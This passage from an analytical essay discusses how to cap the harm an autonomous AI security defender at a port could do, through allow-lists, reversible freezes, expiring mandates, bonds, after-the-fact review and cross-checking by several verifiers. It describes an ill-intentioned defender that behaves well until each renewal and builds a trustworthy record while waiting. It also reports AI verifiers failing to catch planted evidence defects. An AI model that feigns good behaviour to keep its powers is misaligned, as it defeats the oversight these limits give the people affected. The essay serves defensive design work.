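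The result depends on the accuracy of the estimates. B should be net of the harm from honest mistakes, such as freezing the broker's server. Both figures should include everyone affected. The port receives most of the benefit while its customers bear most of the loss, so a port that counted only its own money would grant its defender too much power. If many ports use the same defender, the cap has to cover what the defender could do at all of them on the same day.

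### Substitutes for verified intent

The most direct way to cap the loss is to give the defender few powers and to enforce the limits outside its own software. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, one such rule let an organisation's agents read another organisation's records but not change them. The rule raised the share of unauthorised changes stopped from 16 to 71 percent, and worked the same way whether or not the model had good intentions. It missed the rest because it covered only one command. A list of forbidden actions will usually have gaps like this, so it is safer to list what a defender may do and block everything else.

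Reversible actions lower the loss further. The broker loses an hour of bookings if the defender freezes her server, but she could lose her business if it deletes the server. Somebody other than the port must be able to undo the freeze, though, because an ill-meaning defender could refuse. Even then, undoing the freeze won't recover her container slot if the ship has already sailed.

A mandate can also expire. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a system in which every mandate must have an end date. Kroehl works for the company that runs the system. His example is a shopping agent that may spend up to 250,000 digital dollars per order, place 20 orders an hour and work only from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Its permission lapses after three months, and the issuer can withdraw it sooner. Expiry limits the harm that one decision to trust a defender can cause, though it doesn't expose a defender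 with bad intent that behaves well until each renewal. The limit works only if somebody makes the decision again each time, because a mandate that renews automatically is in effect permanent.

The reasons for trusting the defender could disappear in the first week of the three months. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes that an agent's powers should shrink as soon as the evidence behind them stops applying. Evidence can stop being relevant even if it is still valid. The laboratory's March report may be genuine, but it no longer supports the defender's powers if the port has since changed the model, or if attackers have changed their methods so much that the tests no longer resemble real conditions. The defender might then be allowed only to recommend freezing servers, not to freeze them itself. A freeze already waiting in a queue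 would fail at the last step because it relied on the old permission. Shajari has tested this scheme only in simulated financial trading.

A bond gives the defender's owner a reason to behave, since the software itself has no money to lose. Unlike the optional bond in the American memorandum on private hacking, a good bond would be held by an independent party that pays victims out of it. It would also discourage abuse if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the bond, exceeded what the owner stood to gain. If the port's managers could make $100,000 by freezing rivals' servers and had a one in four chance of getting caught, the bond would have to be more than $400,000. A large port can afford that, but a volunteer group that defends small clinics probably can't, so a strict bond requirement would limit this work to big companies.

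Independent reviewers can judge cases that no fixed rule can sort. In one of Nguyen and Husain's attacks, a single request combined private records from two offices to build a profile of a student. Honest requests involving two offices looked exactly the same, so a rule against them would have blocked normal work. Their system let such requests through and flagged them for later review. The reviewer must be able to check evidence beyond the defender's log, by asking the cloud company for its records or telephoning the broker. Because review comes after the harm, it works best when actions can be reversed.

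Several defenders could check one another so that an ill-meaning one couldn't act alone, but these checks can fail if they are set up carelessly. Zhang and colleagues took six sound sets of evidence and made 24 altered copies, each with one visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot or a reading that a later one contradicted. Two AI verifiers examined every set three times and accepted all 24 altered copies every time. A simple checker with fixed rules rejected all 24, although its designers had written it to catch exactly those four kinds of defect. Both verifiers were GPT models, so they had the same weakness as the near-identical agents in the Hugging Face breach. Defenders that check one another need different makers and different sources of information. If all of them must agree before a freeze, a single ill-meaning member can also block the defence, which is a reason to require two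 out of three instead.

### What the limits cost and who controls them

Every one of these limits also helps attackers. If the port's defender can freeze only five servers, a thief can keep working by renting six. If a freeze lasts an hour, he can wait it out, and if the cloud company waits for a second opinion, he can use the delay to copy more files. In Kroehl's system, an agent gets no permission when the server that lists withdrawn mandates is unreachable. This sensibly guards against a defender that has lost its mandate, but a thief who could knock out that server could also disable the defence.

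This is a strong objection to limits that people set without counting what they give up. A further limit is worth adding only when

(1 − p) × (loss it removes) > p × (benefit it removes)

At 90 percent confidence in the defender, a tighter limit is worth adding only if it removes more than nine dollars of possible loss for each dollar of benefit it removes. Moving from unlimited freezes to five easily met that standard, removing $1.95 million of possible loss and only $5,000 of benefit. If going from five freezes to one would remove another $40,000 of possible loss and $8,000 of benefit, that is only five dollars for each dollar, so the port should keep the five. The more confident people are in the defender, the fewer limits they should want, but that confidence needs better evidence than a good record, since a defender with bad intentions could build the same record while it waits.

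Pettit's worry still applies if the port controls the limits. If its managers cap freezes at five but can raise the cap to five thousand whenever they like, the broker is safer today but still depends on their goodwill. Kroehl's protocol would let her verify, without trusting anybody's word, that whoever sets the rules for a marketplace has followed its own published ones. He is clear that this makes the use of power checkable but does not change who holds it. She could therefore prove that the port had followed its rules and still have no say in what they were. Likewise, Shajari's scheme keeps an agent below a ceiling, but the party that delegates the power, which here would be the port, sets that ceiling.

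For Pettit's purposes, the port must not be able to raise the cap alone. The cloud company could enforce the cap, and a panel that included the port's customers could decide any change. The cloud company shouldn't decide alone, because the port is probably a bigger client than the broker. The port would fairly object that customers don't pay for thefts from the port and may set the cap too low, or that a thief could join the panel by posing as a customer. The port could have seats on the panel and argue its case there, but if it could veto any reduction in the cap, the broker would again depend on its goodwill.
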